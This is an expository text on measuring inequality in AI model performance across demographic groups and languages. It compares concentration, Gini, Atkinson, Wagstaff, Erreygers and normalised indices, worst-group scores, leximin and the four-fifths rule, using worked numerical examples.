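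The study tested a model that identifies skin conditions on 5,420 cases. A prediction counted as correct if the model's top three suggestions included the condition a panel of dermatologists considered most likely. The metric was 80.5% across racial and ethnic groups and 92.1% across the sexes. For conditions other than cancer, people aged 70 and over had the worst health outcomes, but the model did not work best for them. With only two sexes, the rank correlation can show only which one the model serves better, so the 92.1% does not measure the size of the difference.

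Ordering groups by health is reasonable for a medical tool, because the tool exists to improve health. A general chatbot has no such obvious criterion. The same religion may be dominant in one country and persecuted in another, so a single worldwide ranking of religions would be hard to defend. The evaluator then has to use an index that needs no order, or rank groups by a separate measure of disadvantage, such as income, and accept that the result measures only income-related inequality.

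### Zero without equality

Critics can also point to model Y, which has an index of zero even though its best-served group gets twice the accuracy of its two worst-served groups. A model that served everyone equally would have the same index. A defender can reply that zero is correct because the index measures only whether accuracy rises or falls overall with advantage, and Y's does neither. This reply works only if readers know that the index is limited in this way.

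The concentration curve shows inequality in Y that the index misses. Y's least advantaged quarter holds 25% of the benefit, the least advantaged half 43.75% and the least advantaged three quarters 81.25%. The curve runs below the diagonal and then above it, and the two areas cancel. Contoyannis and colleagues recommend checking the curve for this reason, but only 19 of the 44 studies showed one. Reporting the Gini alongside the index would also reveal this inequality.

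A more basic objection is that moving benefit from a more advantaged to a less advantaged unit always lowers the concentration index, and so counts as an improvement, even if the less advantaged unit is already better served. Suppose Y's most advantaged group loses 0.05 and its least advantaged group gains 0.05, leaving them at 0.40 and 0.65. The concentration index falls from 0 to −0.031, but the Gini rises from 0.156 to 0.177. Contoyannis and colleagues note that the same problem arises when health moves from a sick rich person to a healthy poor one, and that the limited evidence on public opinion suggests people may not support such transfers. Someone who thinks good service should compensate for other disadvantages may accept the result, but that is a stronger position than objecting when the poor get bad service.

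Pursuing a lower index can also leave some or all groups worse off and none better off. Schaekermann and Horn give an example with two groups, A and B, of which A has worse health. Two models are each correct 75% of the time for A, but the first is correct 70% of the time for B and the second 80%. The first model scores better on the HEAL metric, although it is no more accurate for A and ten points less accurate for B. Its concentration index is also lower, at −0.017 compared with 0.016. Wagstaff's achievement index avoids this mistake because it gives every group a positive weight. At v = 2, it is 0.7375 for the first model and 0.7625 for the second. Schaekermann and Horn's remedy is to use their metric only with a Pareto condition, which rules out any change that worsens performance for any group.

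## The case for gaps and worst-group scores

An evaluator with four groups can publish all four scores instead of an index. Readers can then see which group the model serves badly, which they cannot tell from a Gini, Theil or Atkinson index. They also do not have to accept anyone's choice of α or ε. For readers who want a headline figure, the gap, the ratio and the worst-group score are simple options.

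### Three simple measures

The gap is the best-served group's benefit minus the worst-served group's. The ratio is the worst-served group's benefit divided by the best-served group's, so it is 1 when all groups score the same and falls as they spread apart. The worst-group score is the benefit of the worst-served group.

| | Gap | Ratio | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X (0.30, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70) | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
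| Model Y (0.45, 0.45, 0.60, 0.90) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Better model | X | Y | Y |
| Model Y with every score halved | 0.225 | 0.50 | 0.225 |
| Model Y with 0.05 added to every score | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Even these measures can give conflicting results, because the gap is absolute and the ratio is relative. An evaluator who gives up indices still has to choose between absolute and relative invariance.

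The worst-group score measures the level of welfare, not inequality. A model that scores 0.30 on all four groups has no inequality between them, but its worst-group score is the same as model X's. Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent approaches the worst-group score as inequality aversion grows without limit.

The gap, the ratio and the worst-group score all satisfy anonymity and the population principle, because relabelling or copying the groups does not change the extremes. None satisfies the transfer principle. If four groups score 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, moving 0.10 from the third group to the second lowers the Gini from 0.208 to 0.188 but leaves all three unchanged. Unlike percentile ratios, they never move in the wrong direction, because a transfer from a higher-scoring group to a lower-scoring one that preserves their order cannot lower the worst score or raise the best.

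### Figures that anyone can read

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions on daily life in the United States but 12% of those on Ethiopian culture. The 67-point gap is easy to understand without training, but few readers could interpret the Gini index for the same two scores, which is 0.37.

Naming the worst-served groups also shows developers where to look for the problem. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tests language models on questions written in the styles of different personas. It lists 14 personas that ranked in the bottom quarter for at least six of ten models on all three benchmarks. Personas with less than a high school education consistently lowered performance, by up to 25%.

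*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) ranks eleven language models by average bias, from 0.269 for DeepSeek to 0.033 for Llama-4-Maverick. It also breaks the results down by religion, gender and race, because a single score per model would hide large differences in how each one responds to demographic cues.

The evaluator has to find the best-served group from the data, not assume it. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) tests three popular models on a comprehension task in 12 languages. The models scored higher in several Romance languages than in English, so measuring each gap from English would have understated the difference between the best and worst languages.

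### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule, a well-known legal test, also uses a ratio. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted jointly with three other federal bodies. For each race, sex or ethnic group, one divides the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. Enforcement agencies generally regard a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but this is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference may still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. An employer can also defend a procedure by showing that it is a valid test for the job.

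The rule covers every group, so it uses more information than the ratio of the worst-served group's score to the best-served group's. Applied to accuracy, it would flag one group under model X and three under model Y, since even Y's group at 0.60 has only two-thirds of the best-served group's accuracy. An evaluator who counted flagged groups would prefer X, although Y has the higher worst-to-best ratio.

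The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in AI hiring tools under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that prohibits job discrimination. The Guidelines' standing has since weakened. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are unconstitutional. It objected that they allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race.

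The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. The EEOC wants to withdraw the Guidelines themselves, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that its proposal went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected final action in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and stated that the withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

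The statute has not changed. In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the lawyer Christopher Patrick points out that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. Companies that sell hiring tools therefore still have reason to calculate the ratio, but they cannot rely on 0.8 as a settled legal threshold. The rule also applies to selection rates, so it never set a standard for how evenly accurate a chatbot or speech recogniser must be.

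### Rawls's difference principle

The philosophical argument for the worst-group score draws on John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Under his difference principle, social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls argued that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule known as maximin.

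The difference principle supports the worst-group score but not the gap. Suppose an update raises model Y's accuracies to 0.50, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.99. The gap grows from 0.45 to 0.49, but the worst-served groups gain, and under the principle a wider gap is not in itself unjust.

The economist John Harsanyi objected that a rational person behind the veil of ignorance would maximise the average instead, because under maximin a tiny loss to the worst-off outweighs any gain to others. Heidari and colleagues' welfare measure, with its moderate risk aversion, lies between maximin and maximising the average.

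Rawls was also writing about how a society's basic institutions distribute goods such as income and wealth. The people with the least of these may not be the people a speech recogniser serves worst. Applying the principle to accuracy is therefore an analogy, and an evaluator has to argue that unequal accuracy matters in a similar way.

### Worst-case evaluation in practice

In *Pessimistic Evaluation*, Diaz (2024) applies the argument to search engines and recommender systems, where evaluators usually average a system's scores over individual queries or users. Diaz argues that averaging assumes a utilitarian view, whereas librarians' codes of ethics often call for equal access.

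Maximin rates scores of (1, 0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0.8, 0.1) as equally good, although the first is better for one person and worse for nobody. It also cannot distinguish between most systems, because they fail completely on at least one query and so tie with a worst score of zero. In a 2021 passage-ranking task, 83% of the systems tied this way.

Diaz therefore recommends leximin, a rule that Sen introduced. It compares two lists of scores by their worst scores, then by their second-worst if those are equal, and so on. Moving 0.10 from model Y's best-served group to one of the groups at 0.45 gives 0.45, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80. The worst score is still 0.45, but the second-worst has risen to 0.55, so leximin ranks the new list higher. Unlike the worst-group score, leximin counts every transfer from a better-served to a worse-served unit as an improvement. But it gives only a ranking, not a number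 to report.

Diaz checked several methods against two conditions. Under the Pareto property, a system is better if it improves the result for someone and worsens it for nobody. Under the difference principle, the system with the better worst score is better. Only leximin met both conditions in general.

The Gini index met neither. It is 0.173 for (0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and 0.182 for (0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3), so it is lower for the first list even though every score there is worse. This is a good reason not to choose models by the Gini alone. But, as Diaz acknowledges, the Gini measures only inequality. Its equally distributed equivalent, which also takes the average into account, ranks the lists correctly, at 0.27 for the first and 0.45 for the second.

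The geometric mean, which is Atkinson's equivalent at an inequality aversion of 1, meets the Pareto condition but not the difference principle. It ranks (1, 0.9, 0.1) above (0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Leximin ranks them the other way, so one person loses 0.75 and another loses 0.65 for the third to gain 0.15. Many people who care about the worst off would still consider those losses too large for that gain.

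Diaz then ranked the systems entered in 24 tracks of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and in three recommendation tasks. Diaz compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Leximin's τ was generally between 0.5 and 0.9 with other methods that emphasise low scores, and generally between 0.2 and 0.6 with the average.

On a 2004 track with 110 systems, leximin and the average ordered about a quarter of all pairs of systems differently (an agreement of 0.47). Ranking by the worst score alone left 54 of these systems tied, compared with two under leximin. In each of the three recommendation tasks, all 21 systems tied on the worst score.

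These results show that leximin can separate systems and that it captures something the average misses, but not that users are better off with the systems it selects. Diaz recommends it as a complement to the average. Leximin adds nothing when each benefit is either 0 or 1, because it then ranks systems the same way the average does. For example, models X and Y tie if each person asks one right-or-wrong question.

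A ranking that depends on one query is fragile. Diaz suggests a smoothed version that averages k neighbouring scores before comparing them, starting with the k worst. The choice of k then matters as much as the choice of ε does for the Atkinson index. With k = 1, model Y wins by 0.45 to 0.30, but with k = 2, model X wins by 0.50 to 0.45. With k = 4, the rule becomes the ordinary average and the models tie.

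### What two extremes leave out

Defenders of indices reply that when there are dozens of groups, the best and worst scores leave out most of the information. Suppose two speech recognisers serve 50 languages, both with an average accuracy of 0.65. The first recogniser scores 0.40 for one language, 0.90 for another and 0.65 for the other 48. The second recogniser scores 0.40 for 25 languages and 0.90 for the remaining 25. Both have a gap of 0.50, a ratio of 0.44 and a worst-group score of 0.40, but the Gini index is 0.015 for the first and 0.192 for the second.

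The gap and the worst-group score also depend on how many groups the evaluator includes. Adding a language can widen the gap or lower the worst-group score, but never the reverse. A model tested in 12 languages may therefore look fairer than one tested in 83 because the evaluator left out the difficult languages. Chance also widens the gap between the best and worst scores when there are many groups with small samples.

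Publishing every group's score answers the complaint about lost information, but someone still has to use those scores to choose a model. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should report whole distributions of performance, between and within groups. They cite, for example, a histogram of how much a new system helps or hurts each user. They acknowledge that a single average makes it easy to pick a winner and that richer reports take more care to interpret.

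### Verdicts only when the curves do not cross

Comparing Lorenz curves is a compromise between reporting a single number and a full table. The evaluator ranks two models by inequality only when their curves do not cross, because all relative indices that meet the basic axioms then agree. The curves for models X and Y cross, so the evaluator does not rank them.

For models with different averages, one can compare running totals instead of shares. Each model's running total adds up its group scores, starting with the worst-served group and ending with the best-served. If one model's total is at least as high as the other's at every step and higher at some step, every welfare function of Atkinson's kind ranks that model higher.

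The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose an update changes model X's accuracies to 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.75. Every running total rises, from 0.30, 1.00, 1.70 and 2.40 to 0.35, 1.05, 1.75 and 2.50, so the update is an improvement. But the worst-served group's share of the total rises from 12.5% to 14%, while the combined share of the bottom three falls from 70.8% to 70%. The Lorenz curves therefore cross, so whether the new version is more equal depends on the index.

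This caution can leave many comparisons undecided. The curves crossed for most pairs of countries in Kuznets's income data, and if AI models behaved similarly, an evaluator could not rank most pairs of them. A small loss at the bottom is also enough to prevent a ranking. In Heidari and colleagues' comparison of models A and D, the running totals cross because one person is 0.02 worse off under D, although the other four gain at least 0.10 each.

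When the totals cross, the evaluator can report where they cross. Model Y does better for the worst-served quarter of groups (0.45 against 0.30), but model X does better for the worst-served half (a combined 1.00 against 0.90).

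## Accuracy or error: scale invariance when scores have a ceiling

Model P answers 60% of one group's questions correctly and 80% of another's. Model Q answers 90% and 98% correctly. The Gini index of accuracy is 0.071 for P and 0.021 for Q, which makes P the more unequal model. An evaluator could equally well use the error rates from the same test results, which are 0.40 and 0.20 for P and 0.10 and 0.02 for Q. The Gini index of error is 0.167 for P and 0.333 for Q, which makes Q the more unequal model.

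Unlike income, accuracy has a maximum of 1, so an evaluator can report it as an attainment (the share of answers that are right) or as a shortfall (the share that are wrong). The gap between P's two groups is 0.20 either way, but a relative index like the Gini divides that gap by the mean, which for P is 0.70 for accuracy and 0.30 for error. Q's means are 0.94 and 0.06, so switching from accuracy to error multiplies Q's Gini by almost 16 and P's by only 2.3.

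Ratios between groups also depend on whether they compare successes or failures. Selection rates of 90% and 98% pass the four-fifths rule, although the employer rejects the first group five times as often as the second.

### Comparisons that reverse

Speicher and colleagues use an example with two groups to argue that a measure of unfairness should take group sizes into account. Of the people who do not deserve a favourable decision, 70% belong to group A and 30% to group B. One classifier has a false positive rate of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, and another has 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. They define the benefit as 1 minus the false positive rate and measure inequality with generalized entropy (α = 2), which gives 0.06 for the first classifier and 0.04 for the second. The same index applied to the false positive rates gives 0.008 and 0.010, which reverses the ranking.

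The variance between the groups is 0.0084 under both classifiers. Group sizes affect the comparison only through the mean benefit, which is 0.26 for the first classifier and 0.34 for the second, and the index divides by the square of that mean. It isn't obvious which version is right, because a person who receives a false positive here gains from an undeserved favourable decision. With the benefits that Speicher and colleagues use for individuals (2 for a false positive, 1 for a correct refusal), the second classifier is again slightly more unequal (0.0015 against 0.0014).

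Switching from accuracy to error can reverse the ranking of two models even when they have the same mean. At an inequality aversion of 1, the Atkinson index of accuracy is 0.056 for model X, with group accuracies of 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, and 0.042 for model Y, with 0.45, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90. The Atkinson index of error is 0.073 for X and 0.171 for Y. Both models have a mean error of 0.40, so the denominator does not cause the reversal. The Atkinson index is most sensitive to the lowest values in a list, which belong to the worst-served group when the values are accuracies and to the best-served group when they are error rates. The index of error is therefore most affected by Y's best-served group, whose error rate of 0.10 is far below the others. The Gini has no such bias towards one end, and it ranks Y as more unequal whether it is calculated from accuracy or error.

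Lin chose the income version of the Gini for class accuracies because it highlights how far the top class is above the mean. For the news article classifier, the Gini of accuracy was 0.21, but the Gini of the error rates is 0.62, because the technology category alone accounts for four-fifths of the sum of the error rates.

If two models have the same mean and their Lorenz curves do not cross, switching from accuracy to error cannot reverse their inequality ranking. Moving 0.05 of accuracy from a better-served group to a worse-served one also moves 0.05 of error the other way, so inequality falls whether it is measured in accuracy or error. The ranking can reverse only if the means differ, as with P and Q, or the curves cross, as with X and Y.

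### Which indices are consistent

Health economists met this problem first, because many health measures also have a maximum. Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *On the measurement of relative and absolute income-related health inequality*, compared Sweden and Australia on the eight scales of the SF-36, a standard health questionnaire. They calculated the concentration index, which measures how strongly health is associated with income, once using good health and once using ill health. On two of the eight scales, this switch changed which country had more inequality. With an absolute version of the index, which does not divide by the mean, the ranking stayed the same on every scale.

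Erreygers (2009), in *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, required an index to have the same value for attainments and shortfalls, and derived two that do, one related to the Gini and one to the coefficient of variation. Lambert and Zheng (2011), in *On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall inequality*, proposed a condition that seems weaker, called consistency. It requires only that the index rank any two distributions in the same order for attainments as for shortfalls.

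*Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables* (Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky, 2025) proves that the two conditions are equivalent. Suppose one model's accuracies are the same as a second model's error rates, and vice versa. If a consistent index were higher for the first model's accuracies than for the second's, it would also have to be higher for the first model's error rates than for the second's. But these are the same two lists in the opposite order, so each list would have to score higher than the other. This is impossible, so the index must give both lists the same value.

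No relative index that respects transfers can be consistent. Halving P's accuracies gives 0.30 and 0.40. A relative index gives this list the same value as P, so a consistent one would also have to give the two lists of error rates the same value. The new error rates are 0.70 and 0.60, which become 0.32 and 0.28 when rescaled to P's mean error of 0.30. These are closer together than P's error rates of 0.40 and 0.20, so by the transfer principle they are less unequal, and the index cannot be consistent. Lambert and Zheng showed that the intermediate indices known at the time, which are compromises between relative and absolute ones, are also inconsistent.

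Absolute indices do better because the difference between two accuracies is the same size as the difference between the corresponding error rates. The variance, the standard deviation and the absolute Gini (the ordinary Gini multiplied by the mean) are all consistent, but some absolute indices are not. In the two broad classes that Lambert and Zheng studied, an index is consistent only if it treats the two ends of the distribution symmetrically, so that a group 0.10 below the mean counts as much as one 0.10 above it.

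One index that breaks this rule averages e^(−5d) − 1 over the groups, where d is a group's score minus the mean. It is absolute and satisfies the transfer principle, but gives more weight to groups below the mean. Its value is higher for X than for Y when calculated from accuracy (0.58 against 0.36), but higher for Y when calculated from error (0.61 against 0.29). *On a family of achievement and shortfall inequality indices* (a 2013 working paper) derives other absolute indices that are consistent, including one that aggregates in a similar way to Atkinson's.

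Symmetry makes it harder to give priority to the people a model serves worst. Economists call an index transfer-sensitive if it gives more weight to transfers lower down the distribution. In a 2010 talk, Lambert and Zheng showed that no index in the first of their two classes, which contains the variance, can be both transfer-sensitive and consistent. They explain this by noting that attainment is good and shortfall is bad. Extra weight at the low end of accuracy helps the people the model serves badly, while extra weight at the low end of error favours those it already serves well.

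Lambert and Zheng also found that the variance is the only consistent index that splits additively into parts between and within groups. Their theorem covers only formulas that stay consistent whatever the maximum score is. Because accuracy always has a maximum of 1, at least one other index is possible, the variance divided by μ(1 − μ). Replacing accuracy with error swaps μ and 1 − μ, so the value does not change. For model Y's two languages, this index is 0.141, with 0.094 from differences between the languages and 0.047 from differences within them.

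### Is consistency too much to ask?

Bosmans (2016), in *Consistent Comparisons of Attainment and Shortfall Inequality*, argues that consistency combines a reasonable demand, that an evaluator who ranks one model as more unequal than another on accuracy should rank them the same way on error, with an excessive one, that both rankings use the same formula. If the evaluator can use one formula for accuracy and a matching one for error, almost any index becomes available again, including relative ones.

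A 2022 working-paper version of the study by Permanyer and colleagues gives such a pair for the Gini. The index for accuracy is the ordinary Gini. The index for error is the Gini of the error rates multiplied by the mean error and divided by the mean accuracy. The error index is 0.167 × 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.071 for P and 0.333 × 0.06 / 0.94 = 0.021 for Q, the same as their Gini values for accuracy.

Bosmans's solution keeps each evaluator consistent, but two evaluators can still disagree. If one starts from the Gini of accuracy and converts it for error, while the other starts from the Gini of error and converts it for accuracy, they will rank P and Q in opposite orders. The same applies to the Atkinson index, but an evaluator who wants to give priority to groups with low accuracy has a good reason to calculate it from accuracy and never from error. No similar reason favours either side for the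 Gini.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements* (Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie, 2015) points out that the evaluator therefore has three options instead of the usual two: an absolute measure, a measure relative to attainment (here, accuracy) and a measure relative to shortfall (here, error). Suppose an update raises the accuracy of P's worse-served group from 0.60 to 0.75, and the other group starts at 0.80. Inequality relative to accuracy stays the same if the other group reaches 1.00, which keeps the ratio of the accuracies at 3 to 4. Absolute inequality stays the same if the other group reaches 0.95, which keeps the gap at 0.20. Inequality relative to error stays the same if the other group reaches 0.875, which keeps its error rate at half the first group's. If the other group actually reaches 0.92, inequality has fallen in absolute terms and relative to accuracy, but risen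 relative to error.

There is little evidence about what people think, and most of it concerns income. Contoyannis and colleagues cite a study in which a third of respondents made choices that fit scale invariance and a sixth made choices that fit translation invariance. In another study, the shares were a third and 22%. Contoyannis and colleagues found no such evidence for health, and people may judge a score with a ceiling differently from income.

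### The Wagstaff and Erreygers indices

The Wagstaff and Erreygers indices adapt the concentration index, C, to scores with a ceiling. Wagstaff proposed dividing C by its largest possible value, given the mean. Erreygers proposed multiplying it by the mean, which makes it absolute, and then by 4 so that it runs from −1 to 1. For scores between 0 and 1,

W = C / (1 − μ) and E = 4μC.

For a scale that runs from a to b, such as a rating from 1 to 5, the formulas are

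W = (b − a)μC / ((b − μ)(μ − a)) and E = 4μC / (b − a).

*Income inequality in uptake of voluntary versus organised breast cancer screening* sets out Wagstaff's formula for attendance at screening, while *Barriers in Access to Healthcare Services in Greece Post-COVID-19* recommends Erreygers's formula for a survey question about access to care.

If the worse-served group under P and Q is also the less advantaged one, the concentration index of accuracy equals the Gini of accuracy, and the concentration index of error equals minus the Gini of error.

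| | Model P | Model Q | More unequal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration index of accuracy | 0.071 | 0.021 | P |
| Concentration index of error | −0.167 | −0.333 | Q |
| Wagstaff index | 0.238 | 0.355 | Q |
| Erreygers index | 0.20 | 0.08 | P |

The Wagstaff and Erreygers indices change only in sign when the evaluator switches from accuracy to error, which health economists call the mirror property. But the two indices rank models P and Q in opposite orders, so requiring the mirror property does not settle which model is more unequal.

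The Wagstaff and Erreygers indices disagree because they combine the Ginis of accuracy and error differently. Contoyannis and colleagues explain that the Wagstaff index is the concentration index of attainment minus that of shortfall. For P, this is 0.071 − (−0.167) = 0.238. The Wagstaff index is therefore twice the ordinary average of the two Ginis, while the Erreygers index is twice their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the smaller number. For Q, the ordinary average of 0.021 and 0.333 is 0.177 and the harmonic mean is 0.04. Near the ceiling, the Gini of error is much larger than the Gini of accuracy, so it largely determines the Wagstaff index but has little effect on the Erreygers index.

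Erreygers and Van Ourti (2010), in *Measuring Socioeconomic Inequality in Health, Health Care and Health Financing*, argue against Wagstaff's version with an example. Three people, ordered from least to most advantaged, have scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and everyone gains 0.2. The absolute differences between scores stay the same, and the relative differences shrink. The concentration index falls from 0.074 to 0.056 and the Erreygers index stays at 0.178, but the Wagstaff index rises from 0.185 to 0.278. Erreygers and Van Ourti find it hard to justify an index that rises in this case.

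They also prove that, within their family of indices weighted by social rank, any index that has the mirror property and does not depend on the unit of measurement either is absolute or has this problem for some distributions. For example, the Wagstaff index has it whenever the mean is above 0.5, a range that includes most scores evaluators would consider good.

The argument is less decisive than it looks, because it relies only on relative differences in attainment. In the example, the shortfalls drop from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The ratio of the least advantaged person's shortfall to the most advantaged person's rises from 1.7 to 3. Someone who cares about who bears the remaining errors could reasonably say inequality has grown.

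The Erreygers index reaches its maximum of 1 only if a model is always right for the more advantaged half of people and always wrong for the other half. The Wagstaff index reaches its maximum, also 1, whenever a model is always right for everyone above some point in the social ranking and always wrong for everyone below it, wherever that point lies.

The odds ratio also treats accuracy and error alike. In a letter responding to Kjellsson and colleagues, Popham recommends considering it. Under P, the odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1 for the better-served group and 1.5 to 1 for the other, a ratio of 2.7. For Q the ratio is 5.4. The odds ratio for errors is the same if the groups are swapped, so Q is more unequal whether we measure accuracy or error. Popham warns that an odds ratio approximates a ratio of risks only when the outcome is rare. The odds ratio for a whole population can also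 differ from the ratio in its subgroups, even when every subgroup has the same ratio.

### Comparing inequality with its maximum

A ceiling also limits how unequal a model can be. The Gini of accuracy cannot exceed 1 − μ. Permanyer and colleagues call this the boundary problem in their 2022 version. As the mean approaches the ceiling, most indices fall because little room is left for variation, and an evaluator can't easily tell whether the model has become fairer in any other sense. Using a consistent index such as the variance does not solve this, because the largest possible variance for a mean of μ is μ(1 − μ), which is 0.25 at a mean of 0.50 but only 0.056 at 0.94.

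In the 2025 article, Permanyer and colleagues start from the most unequal distributions. When scores have a ceiling, these are distributions in which every group scores either 0 or 1, except that one group has a score in between if the mean requires it. If one model is always right for one group in ten and always wrong for the others, and a second model is always right for nine groups and always wrong for one, the Gini of accuracy is 0.90 for the first and 0.10 for the second. For the Gini of error, these two values are swapped. The variance is 0.09 for both models, but 0.25 for a model that is always right for five groups and always wrong for five.

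Permanyer and colleagues' maximality principle requires an index to give all maximally unequal distributions the same value. They argue that no transfer from a worse-served to a better-served group can make any of these distributions more unequal. Economists already treat all perfectly equal distributions alike, whatever their mean, and the principle does the same for maximally unequal ones. Permanyer and colleagues borrow an analogy from the philosopher Larry Temkin, in which two judges who take bribes in every case they try may be equally corrupt even if one tries fewer cases.

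Temkin also gave reasons for the opposite view. A group's isolation may make the inequality worse when it is the only one badly served, and its privilege may seem more offensive when it is the only one well served. Permanyer and colleagues acknowledge these intuitions but find neither compelling enough to rank one extreme above the other. A reader who finds either one compelling has no reason to accept the principle.

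Combined with consistency and the usual axioms, the maximality principle leads to normalised indices, which divide observed inequality by the largest inequality possible at the same mean. For scores between 0 and 1, two of them are

G* = G / (1 − μ) and σ* = σ / √(μ(1 − μ)),

where σ is the standard deviation. Both run from 0 to 1. They have the same value whether one starts from accuracy or error, and from the relative or the absolute version of the index, because the mean cancels.

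Permanyer and colleagues rule out consistent normalisation for the whole Atkinson family and for every generalized entropy index except the one with α = 2. For Atkinson indices with inequality aversion of 1 or more, the reason is that the most unequal distributions contain zeros. The index is therefore already 1 for all of them, and dividing by 1 changes nothing.

The two normalised indices give opposite rankings of P and Q. The normalised Gini is 0.238 for P and 0.355 for Q, the same values as the Wagstaff index, but the normalised standard deviation is 0.218 for P and 0.168 for Q. When each answer is either right or wrong and the groups have equal numbers of questions, the square of the normalised standard deviation is the share of the total variance in correctness that lies between groups, which is 4.8% for P and 2.8% for Q.

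These formulas satisfy the population principle, so they compare a model with the most unequal distribution across any number of groups. Permanyer and colleagues also describe a version that fixes the number of groups. With two groups and a mean of 0.94, the most unequal accuracies possible are 0.88 and 1. Q's gap of 0.08 is two-thirds of that maximum gap of 0.12, whereas P's gap of 0.20 is one-third of its maximum of 0.60. Under this version, Q is therefore more unequal than P even when inequality is measured by the standard deviation. But this version violates the population principle. Duplicating the groups with accuracies of 0.88 and 1 gives four groups with accuracies of 0.88, 0.88, 1 and 1, which are less unequal than four groups with the same mean and accuracies of 0.76, 1, 1 and 1.

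Permanyer and colleagues tested the normalised standard deviation on differences between countries, counting each country once. Between 1950 and 2015, the average rate of survival to age five rose from 0.80 to 0.97 across 201 countries. The standard deviation and the coefficient of variation fell throughout. The normalised standard deviation stayed level until about 1990 and then declined, which means that until about 1990 the standard deviation fell about as fast as its maximum possible value. Infant survival, which rose from 0.87 to 0.98, followed the same pattern.

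The average hepatitis B immunisation rate across 152 countries rose from 0.04 in 1990 to 0.88 in 2012. The standard deviation rose and then fell, as expected when a mean moves from near one limit to near the other. The coefficient of variation fell steadily. The normalised standard deviation was stable at first and then fell, which suggests that the later decline was more than an effect of the ceiling.

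These trends depend on which index one normalises. The 2022 version used the normalised Gini for child survival and school completion, and reported rising inequality as average attainment approached its maximum. This does not contradict the later results, because the normalised Gini gives more weight to how the remaining shortfalls are distributed. However, an evaluator could use the two indices to support opposite conclusions about the same progress.

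### When there is no ceiling: counting tokens

The choice between relative and absolute measurement remains even where a score has no maximum. Language models split text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and the number of tokens affects how long a text takes to process and what it costs. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) includes the Gini index of these costs across languages as a measure of tokenizer fairness. Token counts have no maximum, so they can't be restated as a shortfall in the way that accuracy can be restated as error.

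Mukherjee, Nandi and Panja (2026), in *AdaptTok-Indic*, compared nine tokenizers on Bengali, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Gujarati. ByT5, which splits text into bytes, needed the most tokens per word and had the lowest Gini but the largest standard deviation. Their prototype, AdaptTok-Indic, needed the fewest tokens and had the smallest standard deviation but the third-highest Gini.

| | ByT5 | AdaptTok-Indic |
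|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word, average of five languages | 3.176 | 1.456 |
| Tokens per word, Hindi (lowest) | 3.029 | 1.388 |
| Tokens per word, Tamil (highest) | 3.365 | 1.549 |
| Standard deviation | 0.148 | 0.072 |
| Gini | 0.0228 | 0.0242 |

A 1,000-word Tamil text needs 336 more tokens (11%) than a Hindi text of the same length with ByT5, and 161 more (12%) with AdaptTok-Indic. If users pay per token, the absolute difference affects their bills, and by that measure ByT5 is about twice as unequal. The relative difference matters more for judging whether one language bears a disproportionate share of the cost.

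The Ginis of all nine tokenizers lie between 0.0228 and 0.0247, and Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that their prototype has no distinct fairness advantage. The prototype is small-scale, and they did not test the differences for statistical significance. The choice of languages affects the Gini far more. English needs about 1.2 tokens per word with both ByT5 and AdaptTok-Indic, but adding it as a sixth language raises ByT5's Gini to 0.113 and AdaptTok-Indic's to only 0.042. ByT5's low Gini in the original comparison means only that it splits the five Indian languages about equally finely.

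### Scores near the ceiling

The choice of measure matters when a developer compares successive versions of an AI model, because models often improve for every group at once. Suppose each update to P reduces both groups' error rates by the same proportion, so the worse-served group's error rate is always twice the other's.

| Accuracies | Gini of accuracy | Erreygers index | Normalised standard deviation | Wagstaff index or normalised Gini | Gini of error |
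|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.80 | 0.071 | 0.200 | 0.218 | 0.238 | 0.167 |
| 0.80, 0.90 | 0.029 | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.196 | 0.167 |
| 0.90, 0.95 | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.180 | 0.167 |
| 0.99, 0.995 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.168 | 0.167 |

With the Gini of accuracy or the Erreygers index, the developer can report that inequality has almost disappeared. The normalised standard deviation also approaches zero, but more slowly. The Gini of error does not change, and the Wagstaff index and the normalised Gini level off close to its value.

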